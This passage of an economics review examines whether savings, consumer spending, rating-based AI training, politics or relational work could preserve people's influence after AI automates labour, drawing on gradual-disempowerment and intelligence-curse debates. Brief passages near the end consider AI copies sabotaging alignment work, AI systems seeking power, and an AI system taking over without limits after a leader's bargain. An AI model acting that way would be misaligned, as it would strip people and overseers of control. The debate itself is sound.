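The same three economists explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) why the interest rate should rise at all. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. (People who expected AI to kill everyone would also save less, with the same effect on rates.) In the standard model

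r = ρ + g/ψ

where ρ is people's impatience, g the growth of their consumption and ψ their willingness to move consumption from one year to another. A share whose dividend grows at the same rate g is worth D/(r − g). If ρ is 2 per cent and ψ is 0.5, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent takes the interest rate from 6 to 22 per cent, and the price of a share with a $1 dividend falls from $25 to about $8. With ψ above 1, faster growth would raise the price. Economists disagree about ψ, so the direction is uncertain. (The 2023 paper states this condition the other way round in one sentence, but its own example, an estimate of 0.1 that implies a steep fall in prices, fits the formula.)

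Bond yields have so far moved in the opposite direction from the simple prediction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

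One possible explanation is that AI moves income to people who save a lot of it. In Caballero's (2026) model, from *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, this shift lowers the interest rate over time. Andrews and Farboodi can't distinguish this from several other explanations, including lower expected growth in consumption and safer government finances. Lower interest rates would hurt cautious savers, who would need $3 million to draw $60,000 a year at 2 per cent. But government bonds pay only the return on safe lending, and a new data centre could earn far more. People who want the high returns that Trammell describes may have to own the risky assets that produce them.

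### Savers in general, or the owners of bottlenecks

Some kinds of capital may earn more than others. If AI can build and run almost any business cheaply, businesses that are easy to copy, such as launderettes, will earn little. The profits will go to people who own things that nobody can copy quickly, such as advanced chips, power supplies, well-placed land and building permits. This is a serious objection to the idea that savings will replace wages whatever people invest in.

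*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) expects most asset prices to be low in a world with transformative AGI, but large windfalls for firms that sell AI inputs and have market power. It also says natural resources may gain value if AI cannot expand their supply. Chow and colleagues similarly think land and commodity prices could soar if AI replaces labour but cannot replace land and commodities, though they call that condition highly uncertain.

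Restrepo's proof that workers as a group earn more after automation assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, workers have to compete with computers for it, and the proof fails. The combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, but workers who rent rather than own land could be worse off.

Natural resources may not become the bottleneck for a long time. Trammell puts their share of world income at about 5 per cent, with few signs of an increase, and notes that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. He expects the share to approach 100 per cent only once robot factories and solar panels fill the world. Chips and permits could become bottlenecks much earlier, but high profits on chips will attract new factories, and governments can issue more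 permits.

The usual reply is that savers don't have to guess which industries will profit, because a broad index fund holds shares in nearly every listed company, including chipmakers, power companies, mining firms and landowners. If profits move from software to electricity, they mostly move from one part of the fund to another. This helps a lot because the winners are hard to identify beforehand. Trammell observes that the railways mainly enriched the people who sent goods by rail, and did much less for those who built or owned the lines. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that the chip industry is largely listed and that private rivals would struggle to displace it.

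The index also dilutes the gains. Suppose bottleneck firms earn a tenth of a fund's profits. If their profits rise tenfold and all the other firms' profits halve, the fund's profits rise by 45 per cent. A saver living on the dividends would be comfortable, but someone who owned only the bottleneck firms would have ten times their previous income.

An index fund also can't hold shares in private companies. By Trammell's figures, private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and he expects many of the fastest-growing AI businesses to be private. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that investors pay high prices for AI shares partly to insure themselves against being displaced by AI, but that this insurance is incomplete because they can't buy some AI equity. In its model, cautious households that cannot insure themselves may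 block AI development even when it would be worthwhile overall.

A household that buys the index also gives up most of its role in allocating capital. The fund buys every company in the index in proportion to its size, and the fund's manager usually votes the shares. In a world stock market of $100 trillion, the household with $600,000 owns six billionths of the total. It would have an income for as long as the companies paid dividends, but selling its shares would have no noticeable effect on any of them.

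## The view that human wants will keep directing production

A household with six billionths of the world's shares has almost no influence as an owner, but when it spends its dividends, it still affects what companies make. Some writers think this spending would keep people at the centre of an automated economy, because even if machines did all the producing, they would have only people to produce for.

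Economists call the underlying idea consumer sovereignty, a term that William Hutt popularised in the 1930s. Businesses choose their production methods, but customers ultimately decide what gets made, because a firm that ignores them goes out of business. Adam Smith had put it more strongly in 1776, when he called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production".

### Machines with nothing to buy

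A mine sells ore to a steelworks, the steelworks sells steel to a carmaker, and only the driver who buys the car wants the product for its own sake. The demand for steel and ore derives from her demand for the car. Putting robots in the mine and the steelworks doesn't change this. An automated economy might devote most of its output to chips, power stations and more robots, but investors would pay for them because of what they expected people to buy later.

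AI systems that have no goals of their own buy things only to produce something else, so a data centre's electricity is an input like a bakery's flour. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. He doesn't see why competition would push owners to give that income up. An owner who wants her business to grow as fast as possible can let AI systems run it without supervision, but she has no reason to let them keep the profits.

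Even AI systems that earned wages might have little to spend. Suppose an AI worker earns $1 an hour, and the chips and power to run it cost 20 cents an hour. Running more copies would be profitable until competition between them pushed the wage down to about 20 cents, just enough to cover the running cost. People would then have nearly all the spare money. Davidson says that if the wage stayed well above the running cost, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people.

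The argument also relies on people being the only source of information about what they want. An obedient system told to improve a town still has to find out whether the residents want a swimming pool or a library. On this view, people can hand over the work, and even most of the decisions, without losing influence over the result. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want, could increase their control, because people's own mistakes often keep them from getting what they want.

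This argument shows only that some people's wants will direct production. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people may own the capital and that economic power would become much more concentrated. An economy that served only a thousand owners would still be directed by human wants. The argument also assumes that the machines will obey people. In the strongest opposing case Davidson can construct, people come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own preferences some of the time, and a growing share of the economy goes to ends that no person values.

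### What Hayek's argument covers

The classic argument that only people themselves can know what they want comes from a dispute about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planning board could run an economy by setting prices. Lange thought the board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and cutting the price of anything that piled up.

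Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board would never have the information it needed. Millions of people each hold a piece of it, they have never written most of it down, and it changes daily. He described the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

Prices let people act on information they don't have. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less of it and buy more of its substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hardly anyone needs to know why tin became scarce. A change in what people want, such as a new taste for oat milk, spreads the same way.

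However, most of Hayek's examples are about how to produce things. He mentions the shipper who fills half-empty steamers, the estate agent who knows of a temporary opportunity, and the factory that suddenly needs tiles for its roof. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI can turn much of this local knowledge into data that a head office can store and use.

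One of their examples is a café chain. If the local manager owns her café, she has something to fall back on when she and head office disagree, which gives her a reason to put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. If head office owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination makes the manager's effort more productive, and α the fraction of that effort's value (before any gain from coordination) that she could get without head office. With the rule that the model uses for dividing the proceeds, central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive if

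λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

Head office's incentives are also stronger when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is then better overall. If α is 0.2, this happens when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. But while her knowledge of the neighbourhood stays in her head, head office can't run the café without her, so local ownership, which Hayek favoured, is better in the model. Once AI can copy what she knows, the condition above applies and central ownership may be better.

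AI might therefore overcome much of Hayek's objection about shippers and estate agents. Replacing people as the source of information about their own wants is harder. A planner can find roof tiles by checking the warehouses, but it can learn that a customer loves peppermint ice cream only from her, even if she reveals it just by repeatedly buying it. (Peppermint ice cream is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example of something Walmart's analysts can now work out from sales data.) Wants also change while a plan is running. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) allows for this ignorance by giving its simulated planner only a noisy signal of what people demand.

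But being the source of the information doesn't by itself give the customer bargaining power. If a system can predict her order, she can't get better terms by withholding it. She would still get her ice cream if she could pay for it. Hayek's argument is therefore better evidence that production will follow people's wants than that people will have bargaining power.

### What purchases and votes weigh

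People make their wants count through what they buy, through votes and public deliberation, and through the ratings developers use to train AI. Markets give each dollar equal weight, elections give each person equal weight, and ratings reflect only the people the developer happens to sample.

Markets and elections also combine preferences differently. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that an election commission collects everyone's preferences in one place and applies a rule to them, such as plurality or ranked-choice voting. In an idealised market, nobody collects preferences, and prices emerge from many separate trades.

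Suppose ten people depend on one automated factory, which can make boats or medical equipment at the same cost. The two who own most of the wealth have $400 each to spend and want boats. The other eight have $25 each and want medical equipment. If the factory divides its capacity according to spending, 80% of it goes to making boats.

| How the ten people decide | Boats | Medical equipment |
|---|---|---|
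| Spending, with budgets of $400 and $25 | 80% | 20% |
| Spending, with $100 each | 20% | 80% |
| Majority vote on the whole factory | 0% | 100% |

The ten people want the same things in every row. With unequal budgets, the two owners get most of what the factory makes, but in a vote they get nothing. Neither result is obviously fair. A market gives a minority something, and it lets people show how much they care by giving up other things. But spending shows who cares more only when people have similar budgets, since $25 may be all that a sick person has, while an owner would hardly miss it. A vote doesn't measure how much people care, but it counts those who can't afford to buy anything and those who only live next to the factory.

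Votes can also change how much money people have to spend. If the eight outvote the owners and tax each owner $300, they can pay themselves $75 each. Everyone then has $100, and four fifths of the factory goes to medical equipment without a vote on what it makes. But preferences can't replace wages on their own, because the money to act on them still has to come from capital, the state or some remaining kind of work.

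Public deliberation is meant to improve on a simple count. In a citizens' assembly, for example, a randomly chosen group hears evidence and argues about it before deciding, and some members change their minds. The assembly still weighs people equally only if the group resembles the population it stands for.

### How ratings shape a model

Ratings affect what an AI system recommends, refuses and treats as a good answer. To collect them, a developer shows someone two answers to the same request and asks which is better. After many such comparisons, the developer builds a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

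P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and two points gives it 88 per cent. The developer adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If 80 per cent of raters chose A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

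The developer then trains the AI system to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. Suppose the system was originally equally likely to give A or B. If the training works perfectly, the odds of A against B become

exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the system gives A 80 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, so it gives A 94 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.25 it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. The answer that a fifth of the raters preferred has almost disappeared. A market would have gone on selling it to them, so training on ratings can come close to a majority vote, although nobody has called one.

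The choice of raters can reverse the result. Suppose an AI system advises the ten people's factory, and raters compare an answer recommending boats with one recommending medical equipment. If the developer asks all ten people, the boat answer trails by 1.39 points, and with β = 0.5 the system recommends boats about 6 per cent of the time. If the developer asks only three people, including the two owners, the boat answer leads by ln 2, or 0.69 points, and the system recommends boats 80 per cent of the time.

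Real samples have also been small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73 per cent of comparisons, and a single score for each answer hides their disagreements. Like most raters, they also followed their client's instructions when judging answers.

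Some developers now have AI systems do much of the comparing, using written principles. This shifts some influence from the raters to whoever writes the principles.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

Anthropic calls its list of principles a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to produce one from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and the researchers looked for statements with support across the groups, not just from a majority of participants.

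About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the system accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. The research had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights drawn from the research.

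In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small groups and then gave their opinions. The forum produced advice for Meta, but not a newly trained model to compare with the old one.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways of consulting the public. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, which reports what over 1,000 people around the world thought about how its models should respond. Their views mostly matched OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI rewrote some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. The Model Spec guides later training, so the effect of these changes on any particular model is hard to trace.

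In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside experts, so the public had a smaller part in it than in the 2023 experiment.

These exercises show that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without making it noticeably less capable. But they gave the public little power, because the companies chose the questions and the participants and decided which answers to adopt. A fair sample of a thousand people can represent a country quite well, but it can't make a company do anything. A customer who dislikes the result can cancel her subscription, but that again weights people's preferences by how much they spend.

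### When people want other people

If people want some things only when another person provides them, their preferences might also keep paid work going. Trammell and the economist Alex Imas disagree about how much paid work this would preserve.

Trammell starts with an example that favours paid work, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose someone's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

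where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of goods that have to come from people, such as concerts with human performers. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human ones only a single unit, so the taste for human goods is mild. But extra machine-made goods eventually add very little. If L stays at 1 and prices follow the value of one more unit, labour's share of spending is about 9 per cent when K is 1. It rises to 52 per cent when K is 5 and to 99 per cent when K is 10.

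Imas's *What will be scarce?* gives reasons to think that real tastes work somewhat like this. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 per cent, because people spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas expects a similar shift towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes jobs in teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where the person providing the service is part of what the customer pays for. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for things like dining out, entertainment and education.

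He also reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. People valued human-made work 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but AI-generated work only 21 per cent more. This suggests that people see AI-generated art as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. The experiment is weaker evidence about nurses or waiters, because few people value them for being exclusive.

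Trammell thinks that these tastes will slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it. One reason is that a concert takes up an evening a person could spend on something else, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, she might not go even if the ticket were free. His more important reason is that inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers, but people went on to buy cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth, because other companies invented rivals.

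Imas, whose essay partly responds to Trammell's, says that the relational sector is much broader than performers, and that the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even stay where it is. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objects that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages, and that societies have since become hundreds of times richer but still spend almost nothing on human performers. So what today's billionaires buy may be a poor guide to what people will buy once everyone is as rich.

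Both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share has still fallen because of technology. This supports Trammell's expectation about the direction of the labour share but doesn't show how low it would go. The 50 million jobs don't show that either, because hospitals and schools now employ people partly for their company and partly because no machine can do the work, and nobody knows how much of the pay is for each.

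Even if Imas is right, the relational sector would still pay people for working, so it offers little to someone too ill to work. It also depends on customers who can pay. If a few owners receive most of the income, they can be served for only so many hours, and the rest of the population would compete for the jobs serving them.

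## The view that no route holds once labour is not needed

People who sell data, own shares or choose what to buy all have some economic influence today. Sceptics doubt that this influence would outlast the need for human work, because savings, spending and taxes all come largely from wages. If the sceptics are right, all three sources of influence depend on work and so may not be able to replace it.

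Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest version of this case. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus more narrowly on what states and firms gain from looking after people.

### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about three large systems, the economy, culture and the state:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
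2. People influence them explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
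5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. A government that orders its police to fire on a crowd needs officers who will obey. The officers have no formal say in the decision, but the chance that they will refuse limits what the government can order. A government with robot police no longer faces that limit, even if its citizens still vote. Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it has died out with them. Such a belief could last much longer if AI systems could spread it without human followers.

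This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms would adopt AI because their rivals had, and because human workers come with payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to machines. Students who expected machines to take over a job would stop training for it, leaving employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Wages might rise for part of this time. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Good pay during the transition would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

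### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off but lose their share of influence, while absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them.

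A household whose income grows more slowly than the economy can also become less able to afford necessities. For example, a household might have an income of $60,000 that grows by 2 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 10 per cent. It spends 30 per cent of its income on necessities that need a lot of land and energy. Machines need land and energy too, so the price of these necessities rises by 5 per cent a year.

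| Year | Household income | Its share of the economy (start = 100) | Necessities as a share of its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | 100 | 30% |
| 15 | $81,000 | 32 | 46% |
| 30 | $109,000 | 10 | 72% |
| 45 | $146,000 | 3 | 111% |

The rates are invented, but they show why early prosperity would not guarantee lasting security. After 15 years the household has lost two thirds of its economic weight but can still buy slightly more of everything else than before. After 45 years it can't afford the necessities. The last column rises only because land and energy stay scarce. If AI made both cheap, the household could remain comfortable indefinitely, even though it would be economically unimportant.

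### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on the state to correct the economy, or on public opinion to correct the state, because those with power in one system can use it to influence the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. The same incentives to adopt AI also apply in all three systems, so people cannot count on keeping enough influence in any one of them to correct the others.

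They also argue that solving one problem can create another. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, people no longer need the labour market, but they depend more on the state. The state also depends less on them, because it now taxes AI profits. Economic leverage therefore shifts from citizens to the government.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests a way to reduce this dependence on the state. The state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that no government had to vote for each year. A later government could still take the capital, so people would remain partly dependent on the state.

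Davidson also asks why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another doing so. He thinks people who keep their money will keep most of their influence over culture and politics. One of the paper's authors replies in the comments that the trouble could start with ideas, if people come to believe they should hand power to AI as fast as possible. *Memetic Capture* (2026) also puts culture first. People form the values they vote on through culture, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation of AI, which leads to more AI in culture. This loop is possible, but the evidence for it is still thin. *Memetic Capture* offers social media as proof that the loop has begun, but supports a sweeping claim about elections and trust with an essay from 2014.

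### The intelligence curse

Rudolf Laine argues that money would buy results more easily if AI could do the work of talented people. At present, a rich investor who wants a scientific breakthrough has to find such people, who are rare and hard to recognise, and who often care more about their subject than about his money. With AI that could do the same work, anyone with enough chips could run as many copies as they liked and set them to work on whatever they chose. Someone with talent but no money would lose the usual ways of gaining wealth or influence, such as starting a company or making a discovery. Laine fears a society in which today's rich stay on top permanently.

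In the title of an early version of his argument, he predicted that capital would matter more than ever once machines could replace labour. He meant this as a warning about everybody's position, but some readers took it as advice to save. He accepted that personal finances would matter more over the next decade, but wrote that he would be sad if anyone went to work in quantitative finance because of the essay.

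The essay grew into the series that Laine wrote with Luke Drago. Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten whoever is in power by voting or revolting. A technology company, for example, will do its engineers' laundry if that stops them from leaving. Drago and Laine call the loss of this incentive when AI does the work the intelligence curse, and compare it to the situation in states that live on oil. One sign of it would be a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

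Drago and Laine use the example of teachers to answer people who expect human company to keep its economic value. They agree that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but doubt that anyone would pay for the schools, because educating a child would no longer bring in revenue. This is a good reply to an argument based only on what customers want, but it is less convincing in a democracy, where parents can vote for schools that lose money. The second reason Drago and Laine give, that people can threaten those in power, would still apply there until something weakened the vote.

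They also argue that the curse can be avoided. They propose defending against AI catastrophes without centralising control, building AI that individuals control and that makes people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

### The shared argument, premise by premise

The two works differ in emphasis, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms and governments give people income, bargaining power and a say in what is made mainly because they need people's work.
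2. AI will do nearly all of that work better or more cheaply, and competition will make firms and governments use it.
3. People have nothing else that firms and governments need.
4. Savings and property will not preserve people's influence, because people build them up from wages and depend on the state to protect them.
5. Consumer spending will not keep production directed at what people want, because most of the money comes from wages.
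6. Politics and culture will not make up for these losses, because people's influence there also depends on being needed.
7. So people will lose most of their influence, and may lose the means to live.

Supporters of payment for data deny premise 3 if they think AI developers will always need records of people's lives. They deny premise 2 if they expect paid judgements to last, as Ansari and colleagues do, because making those judgements is work. Supporters of capital ownership deny premise 4. Those who expect human wants to direct production deny premise 5. Imas, one of this group, also denies part of premise 2 by expecting jobs in nursing and teaching to last. Anyone who relies on public payments or a public wealth fund must also deny premise 6.

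Premise 4 combines two reasons, one stronger than the other. The weaker one is that people need wages to save. This hurts people who have yet to buy shares, but not a retired nurse who already owns some. If she can keep her shares, premise 5 is also false for her, because she can spend the dividends. The case against ownership therefore depends mainly on the other reason, that a state with little need of her might not protect what she owns.

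Work also protects owners, argues another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, answering on Kulveit's behalf. Someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may. Today a bad investment or an unjust tax is rarely fatal because most people have wages to fall back on. After full automation, households would lose that second source of support.

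### A few people in charge, or nobody

Davidson accepts much of this for ordinary people. He agrees that once their work has no value, states will have less reason to serve them, and power may pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He doesn't accept that those few would lose power too, unless AI systems were misaligned.

A few dozen people lead the governments and companies with the most advanced AI. If their systems are truthful, they will learn that current policies are about to cost them their position. They will have strong reasons to stop this, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson guesses that outcomes in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. (He had spent a couple of days on the question and called his notes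 very rough.)

He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers could have millions of copies of an AI work on making AI more faithful. The copies would probably succeed if they were honest enough to try. If they sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI systems seeking power.

For someone who owns nothing, it may make little difference whether power passes to machines or to a small group of people, but the possible remedies differ. Taxes, antitrust law and safeguards against coups could all limit the group's power, and its members could also choose to be generous. Such laws and safeguards would do much less about an economy that no person controlled.

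### Who an obedient AI system serves

Kulveit answers that people could lose control of a society full of aligned AI systems, because many of the systems would serve institutions. He uses "aligned" to mean, roughly, that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. A chief executive who stops pursuing profit usually loses her job, so he sees her as serving the company more than controlling it. An AI system that faithfully served a ministry might similarly follow the ministry's interests, while the minister signed whatever it produced. If the government's systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that.

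Davidson asks why the minister wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit is right that a system can be obedient without serving any particular person. But he has not explained why the people at the top, who could still give the systems orders, wouldn't do so in time.

One of the paper's authors suggests that they might give it away knowingly. A leader could accept a bargain in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI system takes over with no limits on what it does. If the bargain raised the growth of her wealth from 5 to 7 per cent a year, an equally rich rival who refused would have only 39 per cent as much as her after 50 years. Rivals would feel pressure to accept too, even if they cared about the distant future. Davidson replies that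 they could hand over to systems that represent their interests, which would make the bargain unnecessary. The author expects such systems to perform much worse than less faithful ones. They disagree largely about how much performance a developer has to give up to make AI faithful, and neither offers a measurement.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, describes a loss of human influence that could begin while people still have jobs. Workers with AI assistants may outcompete those without them, even if the assistants gradually steer the work away from the workers' own values. Important work would then reflect human values less and less, even though people still did it and AI systems owned nothing.

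### Kings, landlords and a thousandth of the economy

Rob Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, in a recording made in August 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin suggested that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow to people. Duvenaud replied with two precedents. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads.

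Another commenter on Davidson's notes objects that kings did not lose power gradually or quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. On that analogy, AI systems would first have to overthrow some governments by force. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual decline, but they lost power to other people, such as factory owners, so their case fits Davidson's prediction at least as well as Duvenaud's.

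Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small part of the income forever. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept a thousandth of it, they would have as much as the whole world economy produces today. He expects a long, comfortable period of this kind. The danger comes later, when so many machines exist that land or power runs short. An acre that supports one family might then look like a selfish waste if it could run millions of artificial minds, and the people in charge might stop respecting the family's claim to it.

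Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. This figure covers other scenarios as well as this one, and he thinks the most likely path is that people lose some influence gradually and then lose the rest to misaligned AI. A commenter on Davidson's notes links the two dangers, arguing that people can survive a hostile government while it needs them, so misaligned AI would be more dangerous to people it had no use for.

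### Whether people could take their influence back

Davidson would leave most of the work on this problem for later, because a gradual decline gives people time to see what is going wrong, and by then they would have better AI to help them. Sudden takeovers don't allow that delay, so he thinks they deserve more attention now.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently. Permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost their practical ability to shape important goals and challenge decisions, and that they have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't by itself meet that test. A country that let AI systems run its tax office would have this kind of problem only if it could no longer replace them.

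Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that sceptics underestimate how hard people would resist. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in their account moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, strike and vote for parties that promise to stop it, perhaps well before AI can do most jobs. He calls such an upheaval, set off by the expectation of advanced AI, a "social singularity". His criticism is partly fair. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, discusses protest, but mainly to explain why AI surveillance and automated police could defeat it.

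Duvenaud gives conflict a larger role and expects it to go badly. People who live on a state payment can get more only by campaigning for it, so many of them would become full-time activists. If the total were fixed, one group's gain would be another's loss, and every group would have a reason to want the others silenced. He thinks a government facing permanent protest from 30 or 40 per cent of its population would either restrict their freedom or collapse. The government would also have less reason to avoid such restrictions, since it would no longer need these people to travel freely and go to work. This is speculation, but it answers Jedlička's point that resistance might stop the decline, because in Duvenaud's account resistance provokes the government to take people's rights away.

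In both accounts, timing matters because people can resist most effectively while they still have labour to withhold. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Workers could press for such a law now by striking as well as by voting. But the tax would not make governments need those workers again, and a later government could stop sharing the revenue.

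## Does human data stay scarce as AI improves?

In late 2026, AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on human judgements and writing, and the spending is growing fast. This shows that they still need something from people, but it doesn't refute sceptics who expect people to have nothing firms need once machines can do their work. Developers may soon be able to produce what they now buy, and even a large market can pay most people very little.

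### What AI developers spend

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, hires professionals to write test questions for AI systems and grade the answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The Information also reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, was taking in $550 million a year in January and now takes in nearly $1 billion a year. The table adds figures from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* and International Business Times Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*.

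| Supplier | Gross revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2.0 billion | yearly rate, mid-2026 | Outlook Business |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | yearly rate, undated | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | undated | Sacra |
| Handshake | nearly $1.0 billion | yearly rate, 2026 | The Information |
| micro1 | $300 million | yearly rate, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Sacra |
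| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Sacra |
| Innodata | $90 million | first quarter of 2026 | International Business Times Australia |

The figures come from different dates, and the one for Scale may be too high, since Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection that Scale's revenue would pass $1 billion this year. Together the eight suppliers take in roughly $6 to $7 billion a year. That total leaves out developers' own staff and many smaller suppliers, but it is less than 0.01 per cent of world output. In the model by Ansari and colleagues, data workers eventually earn about 4 per cent of output, so the market would have to grow at least 600-fold to reach that share.

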